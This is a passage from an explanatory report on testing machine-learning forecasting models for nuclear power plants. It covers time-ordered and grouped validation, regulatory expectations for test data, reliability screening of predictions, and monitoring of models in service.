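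The earlier copying example shows why this is plausible. Copying the adjacent record gave a squared error of 0.02, which was misleading for a planner who would not have that record. But an operator forecasting the next hour always has the current reading, so 0.02 is the real error for that operator. If the recent values also account for all the correlation in the series, a neighbouring record contains no further information about the test record that could leak.

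Developers can check the condition on errors. Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* documents a function for the method, written in the statistics language R, that tests whether the model's errors are correlated. If they are, the cross-validated error may be too low, and developers should not use that estimate.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, replies that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Let μ be the best possible prediction for a record, ε the unpredictable part of its outcome, and m the prediction of a model trained on all the other records. The squared error is

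(μ + ε − m)² = ε² + 2(μ − m)ε + (μ − m)²

The first term is noise that no model can remove, and the last measures how far the model is from the best prediction. Cross-validation ranks models fairly if the middle term averages zero, which requires m to be unrelated to ε. In an autoregressive model, however, each outcome is also an input for the next record, which is still in the training set. So ε influences the fitted model and therefore the prediction m. The resulting bias can differ between models and change which one looks best.

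The bias shrinks as the amount of data grows, so a small model trained on thousands of hourly records would probably show little of it. Lusompa also notes that the bias does not affect the last record in the series, because all of that record's training data comes earlier, as in a forward test.

Drift is a more serious objection for a plant. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) simulated series whose behaviour changed slowly and compared eight ways of estimating future error. Cross-validation was the most accurate without drift, but its accuracy fell fastest as drift increased. On daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015, random cross-validation gave the worst estimates. Cross-validation and forward tests differed by around 10% of the estimated error, much less than the gap on the icebreaker.

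*Evaluating time series forecasting models* used a statistical test for change to split its 62 real series into 31 stable and 31 changing ones. Ordinary cross-validation gave the best error estimates on average for the stable series but was among the worst methods for the changing ones. Over all 62, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the time-ordered tests tended to overestimate it. An engineer who can't tell whether a plant is drifting therefore has to decide which mistake is worse, and for a thermal limit it is usually an underestimate.

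### The case against blocks

Ecologists have a similar dispute about space instead of time. Many hold out whole blocks of a map so that test points are far from training points. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that this makes the test too hard. A map mostly fills the spaces between known points, whereas a model tested on a distant block may have to predict conditions absent from its training data.

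One study tested the argument on a map of forest biomass in the Amazon basin. It treated the complete map as the truth, trained a random forest on 500 of its cells, and compared each estimate of the error with the actual error over the whole map. It repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the cells. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the cells were spread over the map, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods, which kept test points at a distance from training points, overestimated the error in every case.

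Wadoux and colleagues prefer to collect new test data at random locations across the whole area, which gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy however similar neighbouring points are. An engineer could likewise sample a past cycle at random to check a model that fills gaps in its log. But nobody can sample a cycle that hasn't run, so this method can't solve the main problem here, which is validating a model on future cycles.

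Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the simulation and added a case in which the model had to predict a separate region. They agree that blocks are too pessimistic when the training points cover the map well. Their proposal is to match the test to the task:

1. For every place the model will predict, measure the distance to the nearest training point.
2. Choose the test folds so that held-out points lie at similar distances from the points used for training.

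The matched folds gave reliable error estimates except in the separate region. There, both the matched folds and the blocks underestimated the error, because no part of the training region resembled the new one closely enough. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest limiting accuracy claims to inputs no more unusual than those the model was tested on in cross-validation. Doing so brought the estimates closer to the true error.

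The same reasoning applies to cycles. A designer who must forecast all of cycle 12 before start-up needs a whole-cycle test. A plant that retrains its model weekly during the cycle has an easier task, because the model soon learns the new cycle's offset. In the earlier three-way comparison, the squared error was 2.00 on a whole new cycle and 0.75 on blocks from known cycles. After the first few weeks, the retrained model's error should be closer to 0.75, and a whole-cycle test would make it look almost three times as large. The plant should train on data through one week, test on the next, and repeat.

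### Holding out groups of steel

Structured tests aren't always harder than random ones. The University of Sheffield's *Layered holdout validation for predicting material degradation in nuclear applications* describes a 2026 study of how reactor steels change after long exposure to heat. Samuel Eka, a doctoral researcher at the University of Manchester, trained 12 types of model on open data from Argonne. On random splits, most had an accuracy above 90%. He then held out three kinds of group:

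| Held out | Result |
|---|---|
| Every specimen of one alloy grade | Much less accurate than on the random split |
| Some of the specimens from one component | More accurate than for a whole grade, sometimes better than the random split |
| Specimens cut in one direction from one component and grade | More accurate than for a whole grade, sometimes better than the random split |

Eka interprets the results to mean that diverse and relevant training data can help a model generalise even when some of it is missing, but there are simpler possible explanations. In the two easier tests, the training data probably still included specimens similar to the test specimens, such as others of the same grade. A small held-out group also leaves more data for training than a typical random split, and some groups are easier to predict than the average specimen.

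The result shows that a test on an "unseen component" can be less demanding than it sounds. If the plant's next component will use a new alloy, only the first row of the table is relevant. All the models also had trouble predicting ductility, how far the steel stretches before it breaks. The University of Sheffield attributes this to influences on ductility that the source data did not record, and splitting the data differently cannot make up for a missing input.

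### A forecast for the eightieth year

For a reactor's pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the core, the future period may be decades away. Neutrons gradually make the steel brittle, which raises the temperature below which it cracks instead of bending. Owners can't replace the vessel, so they need to know how far this temperature will rise over 80 years or more of operation.

The damage depends on fluence, the total number of neutrons passing through each square centimetre, and on flux, the rate at which they arrive. *Predictions and Uncertainty Estimates of Reactor Pressure Vessel Steel Embrittlement* (Jacobs, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) gives 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre as an approximate upper bound on fluence after 100 years. At a typical flux of 3 × 10¹⁰ per second, a vessel would reach that in about 106 years. One set of test-reactor specimens passed it in the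 equivalent of 1.2 years, but at a flux more than 100 times as high. Test reactors can therefore produce the fluence a real vessel will reach in the distant future, but not under the conditions in which the vessel will reach it.

Jacobs and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten neural networks on the composition of the steel, its temperature, the flux and the fluence. They tested it on random folds, then held out each source of data in turn. The RMSEs, in °C, were:

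| Data source | Random folds | Whole source held out |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from power reactors | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| IVAR test-reactor data | 8.0 | 22.0 |
| BR2 test reactor | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| ATR2 test-reactor data | 32.3 | 47.6 |
| RADAMO test-reactor data | 8.4 | 32.7 |
| Other test-reactor data | 18.9 | 32.5 |
| Average of the six | 16.9 | 29.3 |

The study's main figures are 12.2 for random folds and 29.3 for whole sources, a ratio of 2.4. But the first figure is weighted equally by record, so the largest sources dominate it, while the second is weighted equally by source. When both use the same weighting, the ratio is about 1.7.

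The owner can't get an answer from either of the most relevant rows. ATR2 has the right fluence for a very old vessel, but its flux is far too high, so its error of 47.6 may be too high as well. The power reactor samples have realistic fluxes, but few of them are close to the fluence of an 80-year-old vessel, so their error of 18.2 may be too low. But that figure is pessimistic in one respect, because the deployed model will have trained on power reactor data.

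Jacobs and colleagues separately evaluated power reactor samples with a fluence of at least 6 × 10¹⁹. On random folds, the model's error was 15.2, versus 17.8 for the formula in the current industry standard. This is encouraging, but the random folds left other high-fluence samples in the training data. Training only on samples below that fluence and testing on those above it, whatever their dates, would more closely match the task of predicting the eightieth year.

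### Splitting by condition instead of date

Hydrologists have used such tests for decades because they have to predict river flow in climates that have not yet occurred. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a series of tests, with harder tests for harder prediction tasks. In the differential split-sample test, the modeller divides the record into contrasting periods, such as wet and dry years, and calibrates on one and tests on the other. A model meant for a drier future should be calibrated on wet years and tested on dry ones, even if some of the dry years came first. Models that pass an ordinary test often fail this one, typically by predicting too much water in the dry years.

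Klemeš's four tests have close counterparts at a power plant:

| Test | For a river | For a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | another period with a similar climate | another cycle with similar fuel and power |
| Proxy-basin | a neighbouring river | a similar reactor |
| Differential split-sample | dry years, after calibrating on wet ones | cycles with the most new fuel, after training on those with the least |
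| Proxy-basin differential | a different river in a different climate | another reactor's cycles after an uprate |

The third test would suit an owner who plans to load more new fuel in each cycle. But the plant's past cycles may not differ enough for it to work. At the BWR that Walker and colleagues studied, average output differed by only 0.5–1% between cycles. Training on the lowest-power cycles and testing on the highest would be a weak test of how a model performs after a 5% uprate. Testing on a sister plant that has already completed its uprate would be better, provided that its instruments and simulator are similar enough.

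The test result also depends on how the modeller divides the record into training and test periods. Guilpart (2021), in *Combining split-sample testing and HMM to assess hydrological models*, points out that this choice affects how much variability each period contains. An engineer who tries several divisions and reports the most flattering result has the same problem as a developer who chooses between models on the test cycle.

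A differential test can also underestimate how well the final model will do. A model trained only on wet years may do badly in dry ones, but the final version will have trained on both. A failure is most informative when the planned conditions lie outside the whole record, so that the final version will have to extrapolate too. To check this, engineers can measure how far the planned inputs for cycle 12 lie from the nearest past records, and how far each test cycle's inputs lay from the nearest records in its own training data. The test scores are a reasonable guide if these distances are similar, but not if the distance for cycle 12 is three times as large. This comparison covers only recorded inputs, so it would not have revealed the leaking tube in the pump study, where the seven readings looked normal.

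Klemeš wrote that the scheme contained no original ideas, and that even complete success was "a necessary, rather than a sufficient, condition" for a model to be adequate.

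## What do regulators and standards ask of test data?

Nuclear regulators in the US, Canada and the UK have no rule requiring developers to test a machine-learning model on a later operating period. Most of what they have published on AI is advice, in which they call for "independent" test data but don't explain how to divide a plant's records. A developer could claim to have followed this advice either by shuffling hourly records before splitting them or by holding out a whole future cycle.

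### What binds a US plant

The binding US rules concern equipment, whatever software the owner uses to check it. Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing*, describe the two rules most relevant to condition monitoring, the use of sensor data to judge the health of equipment. The "maintenance rule", 10 CFR 50.65, requires owners to monitor specified equipment closely enough to give reasonable assurance that it can do its job. It ties this work to the refuelling cycle, with a maximum interval of 24 months. 10 CFR 50.55a gives legal force to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for testing pumps, valves and other components in service. A model could help a plant comply with either rule, but neither rule specifies how to choose the model's test data.

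Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 sets quality assurance requirements for safety-related work. If an owner relies on a test programme to verify a design feature, the programme must include testing a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. That wording suits hardware, but the principle is also useful for models, where it favours testing on the hardest cycle available.

The NRC is still deciding what guidance to add for AI. In October 2024 it published an assessment of its regulations and of more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. The NRC still calls the framework "generally sufficient" on a web page it last reviewed in November 2026. That page calls AI "super intelligence", a change in terminology that NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes to an executive order of 29 September 2026.

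The Southwest Research Institute's assessment found potential gaps in 71 guides, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025). The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, systematic tests that cover rare events, and testing and documenting predictions. It also found that professional societies' existing AI standards did not readily fill the gaps. For safety-related software, however, NEI Magazine reports that the assessment found the existing guides adequate, though they might need a supplement.

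An NRC working group then compared nine ways to respond. It preferred various kinds of guidance, including a general regulatory guide for AI, and ranked new rulemaking among the four least desirable options. New binding rules on AI test data therefore look unlikely soon. Dennis acknowledged that the delay causes a problem because, without guidance, neither the applicant nor the NRC reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

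The NRC is also exploring how closely to examine different uses of condition monitoring. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, lists four factors that would determine the level of scrutiny:

- how important the equipment is to the plant's risk
- whether the monitoring describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one
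- what happens if the monitoring fails or prompts the wrong action
- how well proven the technology is

A model that replaced the quarterly test of a safety-related valve would probably face much more scrutiny than one that forecasts steam moisture for fuel planning. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), the agency is preparing for applications that use condition monitoring to satisfy regulatory requirements, especially for inservice testing. A planning aid that satisfies no requirement seems to fall largely outside that work. Participants at the meeting also discussed how far the NRC's oversight extends to monitoring of non-safety systems.

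### What a reviewer would want to know

The best indication of how the NRC might examine a test set comes from a rehearsal. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025), in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, describe a mock application for a system that monitors the purification of liquid sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactors. The system compares sensor readings with a physics-based model and ranks the likely faults. Argonne National Laboratory prepared the application, and Sandia National Laboratories developed the framework for evaluating it. The reviewers' questions included:

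- How did the developers divide the data for training, tuning and testing?
- How does accuracy vary with each input?
- How accurate must the model be before the plant can use it?
- How will the plant decide when to recalibrate it?

None of these questions is about time, but the answer to the first would show whether the split was random. A reviewer who knew about temporal leakage could then ask for a better test.

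Vilim and colleagues also suggest a readiness checklist with four levels of maturity. For performance, testing on a broad benchmark earns the second level and testing on the specific task earns the third. The fourth requires strong uncertainty estimates and testing with the end user. For a model that forecasts the next cycle, the specific task is to predict a cycle it has not seen, so testing on a random split arguably doesn't qualify for the third level. The team presented a draft of its full report in March 2026, according to the programme in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The team has left for future work the question of how to derive a model's required accuracy from its effect on safety.

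The NRC's own research does not set a stricter standard. In their pump study, Villarreal and colleagues shuffled the simulated runs for their fault classifier and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For a test run at 10% severity, there was therefore a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the training data included a run of the same fault at 9.9% or 10.1%. The copying problem occurs here too, with neighbours in severity instead of time. The study was meant to build the staff's understanding of the technology, and it states that it contains no legally binding requirements and does not change any NRC guidance or position. A developer therefore can't cite it as official approval of random splits.

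Godbole and colleagues, whose report carries the same disclaimer, simulated leaks in a reactor coolant pump at the beginning, middle and end of life, and reported test results for each stage. Data organised this way would also allow a harder test, in which the model trains on the first two stages and predicts the last.

### What counts as independent?

The main international statement on AI in nuclear plants is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). It describes itself as neither requirements nor guidance. On test data, it says only that developers use "independent data" to check whether a system performs as expected.

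The regulators do not say which of two meanings of "independent" they intend. In the weak sense, test records are independent if the model did not train on them, which any random split achieves. In the statistical sense, they are independent only if the training records contain no information about the test outcomes beyond what the model will have in use. Hourly records from the same cycle do not meet this stricter condition when they are divided between the training and test sets.

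The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, when the original data no longer represent operating data, from model drift, when the model no longer faithfully represents the process. These correspond roughly to covariate shift and concept drift. The regulators treat drift mainly as a reason to monitor and retrain a model after deployment. They do not suggest using past changes at the plant to test the model beforehand, which is what a future-cycle test does.

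They also consider it impossible to gain significant assurance of safety from testing alone for most AI systems, and they know of no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. The small number of available cycles supports their caution, since a 95/95 statement that makes no assumptions about the distribution would require 59 cycles.

The NRC is working on another paper with its French counterpart, ASNR, and Germany's GRS. According to the NRC, it covers regulators' own use of language-processing software for tasks such as sorting event reports. It is therefore unlikely to settle how to test a model of a reactor core.

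British research comes a little closer to a future-period test. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultant's report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes validation data, which developers often sample from the training data, from "completely independent" test data, which may have a different population profile from the training and validation data. Data from a cycle with new fuel would fit that description well. But the report doesn't require the profile to differ, and data with a different profile need not come from a later date.

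Adelard also considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a model that keeps learning during operation, because the developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. A plant that retrains its model after each outage can avoid this problem by freezing and testing each version before use.

UK law sets goals and leaves the owner to show how the plant meets them. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) applies this approach to two trial uses of AI for image analysis. It warns that shifts in data can invalidate earlier evidence that a system is safe, though it is not a formal regulatory position. Owners should assess the effect of each change, since not every change calls for complete revalidation. A plant with several past cycles could use evidence from them to decide how much revalidation a change needs. If a model's error barely rose after earlier detector replacements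 but doubled with a new fuel design, the next fuel change would need a much fuller check than the next detector replacement.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers advice in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which ONR describes as a broad introduction covering the use of data, the management of AI over its lifetime and the human interface. In April 2026 the IAEA was preparing a follow-up on safety and security. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has also brought experts together to work through a mock case on AI for real-time monitoring of nuclear plants.

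### Planning aids and safety functions

How much evidence a model needs depends largely on what happens when it is wrong. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems by the significance of a failure and by how much autonomy the system has. The table applies their scheme, with some examples added for reactors:

| | People can check the output before acting | The system acts with little or no human involvement |
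|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | forecasting moisture for fuel planning | adjusting equipment with no safety role |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | helping to design or maintain a safety system | controlling or protecting the reactor |

For the bottom left, the regulators call for a robust way to verify outputs, because an unnoticed error could still affect safety. For the bottom right, there may be no time to verify them, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the consequences of its failure. The regulators add that some failures would be so serious that an owner would find it very hard to justify using AI.

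A thermal limit model used for planning belongs in the top left if other safeguards work. An approved core simulator can calculate whether a proposed core stays within its limits, but it cannot check the bias that the model predicts, because that bias is the simulator's own error. That check comes after start-up, when operators use the online values to keep the core within its limits. An underestimated bias is therefore likely to cost money but should not damage fuel.

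The same type of model would need much stronger evidence if its output replaced a detector's reading. If a plant used SurrogateNet, which estimates one detector's reading from others, in place of a failed detector in the monitoring program, an error could hide the fact that the core was approaching a thermal limit. In a BWR, signals from the core detectors also feed the system that shuts the reactor down if power rises too high. If the network supplied a signal to that system, it would become part of a safety function, and the NRC's requirements for safety systems would apply, including those on quality assurance.

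Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's owner generally needs NRC approval before departing from an evaluation method described in the plant's safety analysis report. Designers can still use a model to choose between possible cores, as long as they then analyse the chosen core with the approved method. They could not simply subtract the model's correction from the simulator's result and treat the difference as extra margin in the safety analysis.

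Even a tool with no direct safety role can affect safety. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a model that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the advice is bad, the turbine trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection systems have to act more often than they should. The regulators also warn that AI systems at several reactors could all fail from the same cause. If a fleet uses one planning model at every plant, introducing a new fuel could therefore lead to the same error at all of them.

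They suggest placing conventional limits on an AI system's outputs. For the thermal limit model, software could reject any correction larger than those the plant has recorded and use the usual margin instead. This would catch absurd predictions, but not a plausible correction that is wrong for the new cycle.

### Europe and other industries

The EU's AI Act is binding law and defines test data more precisely than the nuclear documents do. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One of the Act's examples is a system that monitors water pressure to protect a network. A model that only forecasts a ship's fuel costs would not be a safety component.

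The Act defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The Act doesn't list time among these settings, but a regulator could still argue that past data are not representative enough if the system is meant to work after a known change, such as the replacement of a treatment plant's membranes.

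Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. Accuracy must be appropriate and consistent throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must state it. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data once the system is in use. The stated accuracy depends on the choice of test. If the water treatment model described earlier had been a safety component, instructions that gave only its random-split error would have seriously misled the operator.

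The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The date currently in force is in the latest consolidated text of the Act.

International standards bodies address similar issues in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety, which is the engineering of systems that must act correctly to prevent harm. The report distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function, AI that engineers use to develop one, and AI that affects safety only indirectly or not at all. It also covers whether existing safety standards can apply to the technology. As a technical report, it contains advice but no requirements, and a company could follow it and still test its model on a random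 split of the data.

Aviation has more detailed guidance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to define an operational design domain (the full range of conditions in which the system should work), show that their data cover it, and keep separate data for the final test. For a reactor, the domain could specify the permitted fuel designs, power levels and detector ages. A developer could then see that a planned uprate lies outside it. This method works less well for changes nobody thought to list, but a test on a later period can reveal some of them.

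Banking provides the clearest precedent for testing by period. In 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency described back-testing as comparing forecasts with actual outcomes over a period not used to build the model. They also called for observations at a frequency that matches the forecast horizon. The guidance allows a test period earlier than the training data, but not a random sample of rows from the same months as the training data. A nuclear regulator could adopt much the same wording, replacing "period" with "operating cycle".

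### What a future-cycle test adds

A future-cycle test would strengthen the evidence under each of these documents, even though none of the nuclear or EU texts requires one:

| Document | Binding? | Evidence it calls for | Contribution of a future-cycle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.65 and 50.55a | Yes | assurance that equipment can do its job | shows whether a monitoring model still works after an outage |
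| Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 | Yes, for safety-related work | tests under the most adverse design conditions | gives a separate score for the hardest cycle tested |
| Mock review by Vilim and colleagues | No | how developers divided the data, and when to recalibrate | provides a clear cutoff date and a record of how fast errors grow |
| Joint paper by the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | No | independent test data | removes training records from the test cycle |
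| Sandbox report by ONR | No | revalidation in proportion to each change | measures the effect of similar changes in the past |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties apply | representative test data and a stated accuracy | gives an accuracy figure for a period after the training data end |

The test does not cover everything in the table. A monitor needs separate tests for any fault that does not occur in the held-out cycles. For a safety function, the owner also needs evidence about the rest of the system, including whatever takes over when the model fails.

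A vendor may hold much of this evidence. ONR points out that intellectual property can make it harder for owners to get performance data from suppliers, while the owner remains legally accountable. Before signing a contract, an owner can ask for the score on each test cycle, the cutoff dates and the results of a simple baseline. Better still, the owner can withhold the latest cycle's records from the vendor and run the final test itself.

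## How is a model checked once it is in service?

Once engineers have used a plant's latest cycle for a final test, the next fair test is a cycle that has not yet begun. Every refuelling allows a new test, as long as they save the model, its predictions, the baselines and the planned inputs before start-up.

At the end of the cycle, engineers can score the saved predictions to find the error the designers faced. They can then run the same frozen model on the power and rod positions the plant recorded. Suppose the average error is 1.8% of the thermal limit with the planned inputs and 1.1% with the recorded ones. Departures from the plan then account for much of the error, and a better model would not have removed that part.

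A single reactor produces only one such result per cycle, so the owner of a fleet should collect them from every plant.

### A trial without consequences

In a parallel trial, engineers run the model beside the existing method for a cycle but base every decision on the existing method. This protects the plant from a bad model and keeps the model's forecasts from affecting the outcomes used to judge them. If the model forecast high moisture late in the cycle and the designers changed the rod plan to keep moisture low, the forecast would look wrong even if it would have been right under the original plan.

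The plant should decide before the trial which results would lead it to adopt the model. For thermal limits, it might require a lower average error than both simple corrections (last cycle's gap and the historical mean), and no underestimate larger than the planned margin.

It should also decide in advance when it would withdraw the model. The five test cycles in the thermal limit study give a rough idea of what a withdrawal limit can achieve. If the average errors of future cycles follow a normal distribution like the one those five suggest, the chances are:

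| Withdraw if a cycle's average error exceeds | Chance of withdrawing an unchanged model | Chance of withdrawing a model whose error has risen by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 59% |
| 1.8 | 5% | 27% |
| 2.1 | 2% | 10% |

An increase of 0.5 is almost half of the model's average error, yet a limit of 1.8 would miss it about three times out of four. A plant that waits for end-of-cycle scores could use a deteriorating model for several cycles, so it also needs checks that detect problems sooner.

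### Checks before start-up

Engineers can detect some problems before the outcome is known. They can look for missing values, wrong units, a new version of the core simulator, or predictions outside the plant's recorded range. They can also measure how far the planned inputs are from the training data.

LADDR (Laplacian distributed decay for reliability) is a method for doing this. Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, developed it at Idaho National Laboratory and North Carolina State University. It works like this:

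1. For each quantity, the engineer sets a radius r, the distance from a training record at which the score should fall to 0.2.
2. The program finds the nearest training record and its distance d in each quantity.
3. It combines the distances into u = √[(d₁/r₁)² + (d₂/r₂)² + …].
4. The score is 0.2ᵘ, which is 1 for an exact match and approaches 0 far away.
5. The plant accepts predictions that score above a threshold, such as 0.5, and uses another method for the rest.

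Suppose the only input is thermal power, the radius is 1 percentage point and the nearest training record is at 100%. A planned power of 100.4% scores 0.53, so the plant would accept the prediction. After an uprate to 105%, the score is 0.0003.

Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on simulations of Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, a sodium-cooled reactor with two main pumps. In each simulation, one pump slowed down and the other sped up to compensate. A neural network estimated the temperature at the centre of the fuel from the coolant flow and the temperature above the core. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated value. They deliberately made the network inaccurate so that LADDR would have many errors to detect.

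The network trained on a tenth of the data from mild slowdowns, in which the pump kept at least 51.6% of its normal speed. The test used the rest of that data and a second set in which the pump slowed to 38.7% or less.

| | Mild slowdowns | Severe slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, all predictions | 24% | 27% |
| Wrong, accepted predictions only | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Correct predictions that LADDR rejected | 6.3% | 35.5% |

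LADDR removed most of the errors in both sets, but in the severe set it rejected half of all predictions, a much larger share than in the mild set. Slightly more than half of these were correct. The network was almost as accurate on severe slowdowns as on mild ones, even though it had never trained on them. A low score therefore means that a prediction has little support in the training data, though it may still be right.

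*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version called DARE, which averages the score over several nearby records. Of 510,000 predictions on new transients similar to the training data, roughly 80,000 were wrong. DARE rejected all of these, along with 10.8% of the correct predictions. The results for hotter transients would be more relevant to a changed plant, but the published counts conflict, with one table listing 108,590 wrong predictions and another listing none.

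Shorthill and colleagues tuned the radii to let no errors through on the training transients, but some errors still got through on new ones. They recommend setting the radii slightly narrower than the tuned values. Manavi, Chen and Paglioni (2024), in *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions*, propose accounting for how much each input varies when choosing the radii.

LADDR would be much harder to apply to a reactor core. Chen and colleagues tested it with only three quantities, whereas the thermal limit model takes in two arrays covering the whole core. If each of 100 inputs is only a tenth of its radius from the nearest record, u is √(100 × 0.01) = 1 and the score falls to 0.2. Engineers would have to reduce the arrays to a few summary quantities, such as the share of new fuel, and the score would then not reflect any change that the summaries leave out.

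### Familiar inputs, wrong answer

Distance from the training data can reveal covariate shift but not concept drift. Suppose the outcome was always twice the input in past cycles, and the model learned this exactly. After an outage, a change in equipment adds 3 to every outcome. For an input of 5, the model still predicts 10, but the true value is now 13. An input of 5 appears many times in the training data, so the distance is 0 and the score is a perfect 1.

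LADDR and DARE can also compare the prediction with past outcomes, which helps catch a badly trained network. This comparison doesn't help here, because an input of 5 with an outcome of 10 matches the old records exactly. The loss-of-flow tests could not expose this weakness, because the same simulated physics produced both the training and test data. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, use a similar distance to screen predictions of reactor accidents and warn that a small distance does not rule out a large error.

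Drifting sensors are a borderline case. Shorthill and colleagues made a simulated temperature sensor drift upwards by 0.1 °C per second during a loss of flow. DARE rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions, and also 376 of the 691 correct ones. But that drift adds 20 °C in 200 seconds, which soon produces combinations of flow and temperature absent from the training data. A core detector that loses sensitivity more slowly, over two months, may keep giving readings that look normal.

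### Watching the errors

Once the reactor is running, engineers can compare predictions with online values several times a day. They should track the signed error, because a model whose predictions are always slightly too low has a different problem from one whose errors scatter around zero.

Neighbouring hourly errors are so similar that an alarm which treats each hour as new evidence will go off far too often.

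Requiring an error to persist before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms, but it delays the warning. Saxena, Goldfarb and Clark measured this delay in *Unsupervised Causal Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, using ten months of past data from a feedwater pump that nearly failed. Their network predicted 35 measurements two hours ahead, and unusually large errors triggered an alert. The first alert came 5 days and 10 hours before staff noticed the fault on a routine round. Requiring alerts to last four hours cut the warning time to 2 days and 18 hours.

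The persistence rule also raised the measured share of faulty hours detected from 75% to 85%, but only by reducing the number of hours counted as faulty from 995 to 881. The network detected 750 faulty hours either way. False alarms were very rare, at eight hours in more than 5,800, but the evaluation included the hours on which the network had trained. Four of the 13 alert periods occurred because staff had adjusted the oxygen level in the water. Saxena and colleagues counted these as late detections, but an operator might well call them false alarms. A plant running a live trial should settle such definitions before the first alert.

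A large error may come from the model or from the detectors. In a BWR, recalibrating the detectors with the movable probe can help to show which. If the gap between predicted and measured values then closes, the detectors were probably at fault. If it remains, the model is the more likely cause.

### The Limerick detectors

This kind of comparison was used at Limerick in 2023, when Blue Wave suspected problems with several core detectors and the next calibration confirmed them. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024), taking those detectors offline until then let the plant keep running within its licence.

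Blue Wave's November 2023 slides, *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors*, describe what appears to be the same event, in which seven suspect detectors had pushed a thermal limit value up to 0.975. According to the slides, the operators already suspected that some detectors were faulty but could not check quickly. Blue Wave's contribution was to identify which ones were wrong by ranking all the detectors from most to least suspect.

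The case is good evidence because Blue Wave identified the detectors before the calibration, so the result could not have influenced its answer, and because a separate instrument confirmed that answer. But we can infer little from one success about how often the tool is right. With one correct warning out of one, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of correct warnings is 5%. Counting the seven detectors as separate successes would raise the bound to 65%, but they belong to a single episode and may have shared a cause.

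The case also provides no evidence about missed faults. If 20 detectors had been out of calibration and the tool had flagged seven of them, the published account could have been the same. Both accounts come from interested parties, since the Department of Energy funded the project and Blue Wave sells the tool.

Constellation could answer these questions from routine records. Each probe calibration checks every detector, including those that no one suspected. With 172 detectors and a calibration every two months, a 22-month cycle provides almost 1,900 comparisons. If engineers saved the tool's list of suspect detectors before each calibration, they could count the correct warnings, false alarms and missed faults.

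False alarms matter for safety here. Taking the seven detectors offline lowered the reported limit value by 0.02. If those detectors had been reading correctly, the core would have been closer to its limit than the operators could see. A plant that disconnects detectors because a model flagged them should therefore run the probe soon afterwards.

### A new model after every cycle

Each outage gives the plant another cycle of data. Retraining on it will often improve the next forecast, but it also produces a new model. In the four-round test on eleven cycles, the scores come from four different models, none of which will be used for cycle 12. These scores are evidence for the training procedure, and they apply to the new model only if engineers follow the same procedure and that procedure happens to produce a typical result.

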